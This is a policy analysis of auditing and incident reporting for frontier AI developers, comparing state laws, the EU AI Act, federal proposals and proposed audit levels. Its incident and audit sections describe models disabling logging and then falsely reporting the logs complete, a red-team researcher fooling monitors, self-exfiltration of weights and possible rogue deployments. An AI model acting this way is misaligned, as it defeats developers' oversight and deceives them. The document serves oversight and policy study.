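Rotation rules require a company to change auditors after a set number of years. This limits how much future business an auditor can protect by lying. It also makes a lie more likely to be discovered, because the next auditor may find what the last one hid.

The evidence on compulsory auditor rotation is not encouraging. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant, and they still concealed about two-thirds of violations. An auditor who must give up one plant still wants to attract others, and being lenient helps. Rotation can also give a company an excuse to replace an auditor who asks awkward questions, and the new auditor has to learn the site from the beginning. Part of the problem at Brumadinho was that Vale could change auditors too easily. Three former heads of the SEC supported compulsory rotation of US financial audit firms in 2002,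 but Congress required only the partner in charge of the audit to change.

A cooling-off period stops auditors from taking a job with a company soon after auditing it, as EPA's two-year ban would. The hope of a better-paid job there may sway an individual auditor even when the audit firm has nothing to gain. The argument is sensible, but the Gujarat experiment did not test it. A ban on jobs would have done nothing about TÜV SÜD's contracts, and in a small field it may discourage good people from becoming auditors. A short ban is probably still worth having as a supplement.

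### Accreditation and liability

Accreditation, the official approval an auditor needs to practise, excludes people without the right qualifications and gives the rest something to lose, which raises L. But if nobody checks their reports, the chance of losing accreditation is close to zero. Gujarat's auditors had degrees in the right subjects and had to requalify every two years, but many still made up readings. A regulator may also hesitate to withdraw an auditor's accreditation when there are few others. Brazilian courts banned TÜV SÜD from issuing new certificates in the country only after the dam had collapsed.

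Liability to third parties raises L further by letting victims sue the auditor. At Brumadinho, a 1 in 150 chance of having to pay €600 million would have cancelled out the auditor's gain from signing, even if signing protected the full €4 million of contracts. But the deterrent was weaker for the people who decided whether to sign, because they would not have paid most of the damages themselves and would have faced an angry client straight away if they refused.

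They could also doubt that TÜV SÜD would ever pay. The Munich claimants must rely on Brazilian law in a German court and answer the parent company's argument that its subsidiary acted alone. The claimants also argue that refusing the certificate would have led to evacuations and restrictions at the mine. TÜV SÜD replies that nobody has conclusively established a causal link between the certificate and the collapse. Almost eight years after the disaster, nobody knows whether an auditor in this position is liable. If the claimants win, other auditors will have more reason to refuse a doubtful certificate.

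A small audit firm could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, just as West Fertilizer could not, so liability would do little to deter it. Fear of lawsuits can also make auditors write vague or heavily qualified reports. The conditions on the Brumadinho certificate show how an auditor can sign and still keep grounds to deny responsibility.

### An overseer for auditors

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee financial auditors, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The board is a private non-profit body supervised by the SEC. It decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects a selection of their audits, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. Fees on listed companies provide most of its budget, so the audit firms can't cut off its money. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so what an auditor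 gains by being lenient with a client is largely unchanged. The board instead deters lenient audits by raising the chance that they are exposed and the penalty if they are.

Evidence from Gujarat gives this approach some indirect support, since auditors there became more accurate after a single unexpected back-check. But the back-checkers went to the plant and measured the pollution again, while the board's inspectors mainly review an auditor's files. A file review can reveal missing work and weak reasoning, but it is less likely to catch invented readings that look plausible, as many of those in Gujarat did.

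An overseer also has to keep its inspection plans secret. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the board who brought confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG then reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. An overseer therefore needs cooling-off rules for its employees. Duflo and colleagues similarly worried that their back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had run longer than two years.

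The best way to keep auditors honest depends on how easily someone else can repeat their work. Pollution and pipe thickness can be measured again, so random back-checks make lying risky even if the company still hires the auditor. Much of safety management can't be re-checked so easily, and a dishonest auditor is unlikely to be caught, whatever the penalty. In those cases, a regulator can do more by reducing what auditors lose by being honest, by choosing the auditor and paying them from a common fund.

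## What AI laws require before and after an incident

In Gujarat and at Brumadinho, laws required companies to hire auditors. As of early December 2026, no US state requires this of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Illinois will be the first to do so, in January 2028. Until then, the binding US rules on catastrophic risks from AI mostly require developers to publish their own safety plans and report certain incidents.

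Three states have passed such rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three use the same core template. They cover models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and most of their duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

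The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply.

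| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who examines | What is published | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office reviews the report | Yearly anonymised summary | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator | Yearly report by that office | $1 million, then $3 million |
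| Illinois, SB 315: incidents | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk | State emergency agency and attorney general review the report | Yearly anonymised summary from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act: incidents | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office | No duty to publish the report | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
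| Illinois, SB 315: audit (from January 2028) | Calendar: every year | Publication within 30 days of the auditor's report | Third party hired by the developer | Summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act: evaluation | AI Office decides that it needs one | None | AI Office or experts it appoints | No duty to publish | As for incidents |
| US framework of June 2026 | Release of a model above a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies | Nothing; the process is confidential | None; voluntary |

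### Which incidents count

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that the state Senate passed, has the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model.
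- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

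The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. California chose this deliberately. Amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. So if thieves copy the weights of a model that could help build a weapon, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under these laws until someone is hurt.

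It also isn't clear how much harm the second category requires. A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk hasn't materialised until the harm passes 50 casualties or $1 billion. On that reading, a model that broke into a hospital's computers and did $200 million of damage would not count. By comparison, a chemical company has to tell the Chemical Safety Board about a release that does $1 million of damage.

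Only the fourth category covers events before any harm occurs. Suppose a model working on an ordinary programming task switches off the logging its developer relies on, then reports that the logs are complete. The developer may have to report this even if nothing else went wrong. The exemption for tests covers only those meant to elicit deception, so the same behaviour in a test of chemistry knowledge could still count.

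But the category covers only cases where the model deceives its own developer, so an attack on an outside company doesn't qualify unless the model also hid it from the developer. A model that openly refuses to stop and keeps running doesn't qualify either. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased". NRC analysts make similar judgements with the help of a risk model of each plant and a threshold of one in a million, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent.

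A narrow definition makes a report before the first AI catastrophe less likely, even if developers report everything the law requires. With ten precursors for every catastrophe, the chance under the precursor formula would fall from 91 to 50 percent if only one precursor in ten met the definition. It would fall further because developers can't report deception they haven't noticed.

### What happens after a report

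The states differ more in their deadlines than in their definitions of an incident. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for its own investigation to finish. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only to events that already meet the definition, so it doesn't cover near misses.

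The reports can be very short. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the contents of a New York report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Illinois requires much the same. State officials must review the report, but neither the Illinois bill nor SB 53 creates a team of investigators or gives officials the right to enter the developer's offices. An attorney general can sue over a violation. These laws therefore set up incident reporting, but not inspections like those OSHA or the NTSB would carry out after an incident.

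The EU's definition is broader in some ways, because a single death qualifies and the act sets no billion-dollar threshold. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under the code of practice, developers have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious incidents. Its examples of a serious breach include theft of a model's weights and cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside system.

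The following invented cases show where the two approaches differ.

| Event | Reportable in the three states? | Reportable under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| A developer loses control of a model, and one person dies | Yes | Yes, within 10 days |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring, and no harm or breach follows | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
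| Engineers discover that their monitoring software stopped working a month ago, and know of no harm | No | No |

The last case is a latent failure. A nuclear plant would have to report the equivalent within hours, but neither approach treats a broken safeguard at an AI developer as an incident. The code does require a fuller account after a serious incident. The developer must analyse the root cause and include any pattern it has noticed that may be connected, such as data on near misses. This would help an investigator, but it would come too late to help prevent the incident.

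California may widen its definition of a reportable incident. In September the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state agencies for advice on making a range of loss-of-control incidents reportable, after AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The resulting report recommends broader reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also proposes letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model and requiring the emergency office to investigate after each order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These proposals are not binding unless the legislature, which returns on 7 December, passes them.

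### The annual audit in Illinois

Of the three state laws, only SB 315 requires regular outside review of developers. Large developers must hire a third party to audit them every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028. Under the Senate's version, a developer that first passes the revenue threshold after the audits start gets a 90-day grace period.

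The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer handles ten subjects, including deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased weights, and managing risks from using its own models internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

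The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. This is a limited management-system audit, because the developer sets its own thresholds and safeguards and the auditor mainly checks whether it keeps to them. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass easily. Developers also have some reason to be vague, since the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

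Incident reporting is in a different section of the bill, so an auditor doesn't have to check directly whether the developer reported its incidents. The auditor can probably examine this anyway, because the framework has to cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. The gap is still odd, because the bill lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law only if that law requires audits of incident reporting.

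The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These conditions would stop a developer from hiring its own investor as auditor, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can pick another one the next year. The bill has no cooling-off period for auditors who want a job with the developer. It's unclear whether selling the developer other services counts as a financial interest. If it doesn't, an auditor could be in the same position as TÜV SÜD was at Brumadinho.

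The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict notes and copies. Developers have good reasons to guard their secrets, but auditors who can't keep notes will struggle to show later how they reached a finding, and a back-checker would have little to work from. The bill doesn't explicitly give auditors the right to interview staff or test a model, so the depth of an audit may depend on what the auditor can negotiate.

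Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why. If officials ask for the report, the bill again gives them access "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit. But the bill gives the state no clear right to see an unredacted report before a lawsuit.

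If an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring misses a certain kind of attack, the developer could reasonably want to hide that from the public, but the state would get the same redacted report. California's expert report recommends that auditors give regulators their unredacted findings. Developers that sign the EU code already have to give the AI Office their full frameworks.

The Illinois bill doesn't require the developer to fix what the auditor finds, or even to respond. EPA's 2024 rule gave chemical companies 90 days to decide what to do about each finding. Under the bill, pressure would come from publicity and from the attorney general, who could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for the same developer.

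### Whether there is anyone to do the audits

One objection to these laws is that they rely on a profession that barely exists. Financial auditors have had generations to agree on what a proper audit involves, while standards for auditing frontier AI are still being developed. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed two California bills on auditors partly for this reason, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposal for federal rules would require building a set of private assessors from scratch for only about five frontier developers, and that government testing could be quicker and more independent.

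Supporters reply that nobody will train as an auditor until developers have to hire one. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the signing of the act and the first audits. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verifiers, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can.

California doesn't require audits, but in September it passed two laws on who may carry them out, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may audit an AI company's compliance with California law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. They must keep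 their reports for ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary, more demanding tier of "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The governor ordered officials to publish the criteria for that tier by May 2027 and to open the register by December 2027, just before the Illinois audits begin.

A mandate will produce auditors, but ensuring they are honest is harder, as Gujarat's experience showed. The small number of AI developers adds to the problem. If six developers divided their audits evenly among three firms, each firm would have two clients, and an unfavourable report would put half its audit income at risk. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are already "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reported.

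California's experts suggest that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. Paying the auditors from a common fund should also be feasible, since Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of running its act, and so will New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. With so few developers, the Institute for Security and Technology may well be right that a government team would be simpler, if the government could hire the people.

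Six technology companies have agreed to hire external auditors sooner than Illinois requires. Their executives signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed to have internal controls on dangerous uses of their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against.

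### Government access before a release

The EU's AI Office has the strongest power to examine a model before anything has gone wrong. It can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, and can ultimately order a model off the market. But the AI Office has no duty to inspect, so it could go years without evaluating a model if no one raised a concern, whereas US offshore inspectors have to visit every platform annually.

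Under the code, developers also send the AI Office a safety report on each new model by its release or shortly after. They generally have to bring in independent evaluators, unless they can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The trigger is a change, in this case a new model whose abilities exceed a benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the benchmark is classified and that the order disclaims any power to license models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House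 to publish the framework built on the order. While the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what the agencies test or what they do if a model fails.

The administration's current approach may be less voluntary than it looks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require government approval before a release, as in effect formalising that approach. The bill is one of three serious proposals for federal rules on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

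| Bill | Who would examine the developer | Distinctive feature | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July; Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A model needs approval before release | Introduced on 3 December |
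| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal use as well as before release | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the NRC's resident inspectors. It would let the government set safety standards that models must meet and limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Unlike the June framework, it would require testing before internal use, which is important because a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and two Democratic sponsors (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three and the only bipartisan one. The original FRONTIER Act also had a Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, but he hasn't formally joined the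 revised version.

The bills have changed quickly. The original FRONTIER Act would have brought the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control, according to Trahan's office (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, September 2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could go ahead even if one of them passed.

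None of these bills is close to passing. They expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the government evaluators would probably arrive around the end of 2028, about a year after the first Illinois audits are due to begin.

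## What an audit of an AI developer would examine

SB 315 requires auditors to judge whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but it lets them decide most of the method. To check the promises in a framework, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or guarding model weights against theft, an auditor would have to examine six parts of the developer's work.

### Six things to examine

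An audit would start with the developer's risk assessments, because the developer uses them to decide which safeguards a model needs. Published reports are a poor guide to these assessments. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each gave useful details about chemical and biological tests that the others left out. An auditor would ask for the raw results, earlier drafts of the assessment, any written objections, and the record of who approved the release and when. It would be an obvious failing if managers had approved the release before the last results came in.

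A conclusion that is stronger than its evidence is harder to spot. METR, the non-profit evaluator, found one when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was a chance below 50 percent. Five people at first gave other answers. After Anthropic went back to them, 15 of the 16 had chosen the lowest answer and one had never answered directly. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months in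 public use.

To test the safeguards on a released model, the auditor needs the exact configuration that customers use, including the filters, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the tools it can operate. The auditor would then try to get past the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, explains in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that a safeguard that blocks a direct request may fail against an indirect one. Testers should also split a harmful task across several accounts so that each request looks innocent, as real attackers have done. A typical failing would be a filter that engineers loosened after it passed its tests.

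Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. An auditor would ask for a list of these models, a description of what each can reach on the company's network, and logs of what each did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) describes practices that range from applying the same risk management to internal and external use to having no formal requirements for internal use. The auditor would count it as a failing if a model could switch off its own monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard to do, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

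The auditor would ask who can copy the model's weights, where every copy is, and what outside security testers have found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company may protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its weights more exposed. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the public service's safeguards. An auditor might find a forgotten copy in a customer's data centre, or a former employee whose password still works.

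To examine incident handling, the auditor needs a log of incidents and near misses, including those the developer decided not to report. As with Boeing's removal records, the log alone is not enough, so the auditor should also pick perhaps 20 alerts from the monitoring software and trace each to the person who dealt with it. This may show that some alerts were ignored, or that the same fault came back after the company closed the case.

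Finally, the auditor would examine how staff can raise concerns. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or think a confidentiality agreement forbids them to speak. The auditor would read those agreements, interview people privately, and find out what happened to earlier concerns and to the people who raised them. An anonymous survey would also help. Brundage and colleagues cite such a survey of Boeing employees who certified parts on the FAA's behalf, in which 39 percent perceived undue pressure from managers and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Similar results at an AI developer would be a failing, even if its written policy were good.

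### Turning promises into checks

Many promises in safety frameworks are too vague to audit as written. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each one into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. If a developer promises to keep its safety argument for a model accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection. Some wording can't be translated because the developer would comply with it whether or not it acted. For example, Anthropic's framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions.

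Homewood and colleagues mainly consider whether a company follows its framework rather than whether the framework is adequate. Their cheapest option for a compliance review relies on public statements, organisation charts, board minutes and similar sources. An auditor who used only these would learn what the company intends to do but very little about what it does. More thorough options add internal records and staff interviews, and the most thorough also add system logs and live tests.

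Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use non-public information both to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. A developer with a vague framework could pass an audit in Illinois, but the evaluation would make passing harder. They acknowledge that current laws contain few substantive standards, so auditors would have to rely heavily on best practices that the industry is still working out.

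The paper also recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because even an accurate audit of one model can be misleading. That model may be the safest of the company's many models, or engineers may have changed its settings since the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for example when a developer gives a well-behaved chatbot tools and hours to work unattended. These are good reasons for a broad scope, although several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI and could gain business from broader audits.

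### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor takes on trust. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Feasible when, as the authors judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
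| 2: moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if significant investment began soon |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

At level 1, the auditor tests one system through an API, the connection that lets outside software send requests to a model. The developer provides several versions of the system and a few documents, lets the auditor switch off filters, and shares the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but mostly relies on the developer's claims for the rest.

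A level 2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. It reads unredacted safety documents and records of decisions, interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the developer's tests, and checks that customers are using the same model that was tested. Of the four levels, this is the closest to the management-system audits of offshore operators. It should reveal careless work or selective reporting of favourable results, but it can miss problems outside the sample and is not designed to catch a developer determined to deceive the auditor.

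At level 3, the audit covers everything the company does. The auditor can inspect the inner workings of any model and follow major decisions as managers make them. Compute accounting, a record of what the company's chips were doing, helps reveal hidden models. If the chips did far more work than the listed training runs required, a run may be missing from the list. At this level, someone other than the developer has to pay the auditor.

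A level 4 auditor assumes that the developer may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams check the same facts, make unannounced visits and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Insiders can earn a bounty for revealing hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues draw on arms control for this level, which they think the United States and China might need to verify that both were keeping to shared safety standards.

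The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold in the state laws.

The main obstacle to levels 3 and 4 is proving that nothing is missing. Compute accounting would not reveal an engineer quickly disabling a safety feature or someone carrying a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. The auditor also needs continuous access to the information the developer most wants to protect. Cryptography could let a developer prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, but the method still takes too much computing to use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried software that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems not in public use.

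Part of level 3 needs no new technology, because auditors could work inside the company as the NRC's resident inspectors do. At Davis-Besse, though, the inspectors had nearly all the evidence and did not understand it. The four levels describe access and effort, and nobody has measured the probability of detection at any of them. A level 3 auditor who doesn't know how to recognize signs of danger could find less than a good auditor at level 2.

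### Findings that expire

Inspectors can expect a platform to be much the same a month later, but an AI developer may change its models and filters within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to review each part of the company about as often as that part changes. Governance, safety culture and security would get a deep review once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident could trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor model behaviour and settings.

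Each finding would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse after a material change to any of them. If a developer made such changes at random times, every two months on average, and was audited once a year, as in Illinois, a finding would be valid for about two months and out of date for the other ten.

There is no agreement yet on which changes to an AI system should void an audit's findings. If minor changes count, findings will lapse so often that people stop paying attention, but if few changes count, people will keep relying on outdated findings. The auditor also has to find out that a change was made. Outsiders may be able to recognise altered weights from a model's answers, but researchers have hardly studied whether outsiders could detect a new filter or new instructions.

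Brundage and colleagues also want audited companies to stop paying their auditors directly. They suggest the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or businesses that use AI in high-risk work. They don't choose between these, because there is little evidence, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. The Gujarat experiment supports a common fund. Insurers seem less promising for catastrophic risks, because a policy may cover only a small part of the damage, as happened at West Fertilizer.

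Changing who pays would not remove an audit firm's dependence on a few clients. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. The authors think AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum describes a more modest role for outsiders, who can confirm a developer's own tests, try different ones, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Its account explicitly excludes broader auditing and compliance with regulations.

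| | Frontier Model Forum | Homewood and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models and their safeguards | Whether the company follows its safety framework | The whole company |
| Access | The minimum necessary | From public documents to live systems, depending on the option | Deeper at each level |
| Timing | When developers expect useful results | As needed, or every 12 months | Matched to how fast each part changes |

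The forum has some reason to limit auditors' access, because a thief might find it easier to steal from an auditor than from a developer. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. But if the developer decides what access is necessary, it can withhold evidence of its own mistakes, perhaps without realising. The forum acknowledges that documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

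There is less disagreement about technical methods. The forum suggests repeating the most important tests, such as those where a model fell just short of a danger threshold. Any auditor could adopt this practice, which is useful because a small error in such a test could reverse the conclusion.

### What outsiders have been allowed to see

Outside evaluators' access has improved quickly from a low base. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside evaluators could only send requests to a model, as ordinary users do. Those with early access rarely got it more than a few weeks before release. Even the deepest assessments they knew of had involved only limited internal documents, some chains of thought, versions of models trained not to refuse requests, written assurances from the companies and one staff interview. They knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's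 safety culture.

Outside review of AI developers made some progress in 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists work on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a review of OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss, in which outsiders commented on drafts of the risk assessment. Anthropic let METR read an unredacted report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, so that METR could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

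The broadest access so far came in an exercise between 16 February and 16 March 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it privately how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

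The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they mattered to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. Developers give METR model access and usage credits for its research.

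Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review of its staff survey. It let the critical review appear without redactions, but a less confident company might not have. The 2026 work probably falls between levels 1 and 2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. It covered much more than a single released model, but METR still depended on what the companies agreed to share. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

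### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer tells the public, "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before internal use." An auditor first has to settle what this claim covers. "Every model" might include versions that engineers retrain for a single task. "Internal use" might begin when one engineer tries the model, or only when the whole company gets access.

Even "test" could mean either weeks of work by biologists and hackers or a comparison with an older model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists such comparisons among the common types of assessment. If a new model consistently scores lower on biology questions than one the developer has already assessed, the developer may infer that the new model is less risky. This may be reasonable for a small model, but the auditor should record which models the developer assessed only by comparison.

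At level 1, the auditor asks for a list of models and their test reports. In this invented case, the developer lists 31 models and has a report for each, dated before the model's official internal launch. The auditor repeats a few tests on one of the models and gets similar results. These checks can't confirm that the developer tested every model, because an untested model may also be missing from the list, and reading all 31 reports would not reveal it.

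At level 3, the auditor starts from records that the testing team doesn't control, such as training runs, stored weights and logs of which models staff used. These show 40 models in internal use, nine of which have no test report. Even a random sample of ten models from the logs would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the nine. The logs also show that engineers were using three of the listed models two weeks before those models were tested. The claim is therefore true of 28 of the 40 models.

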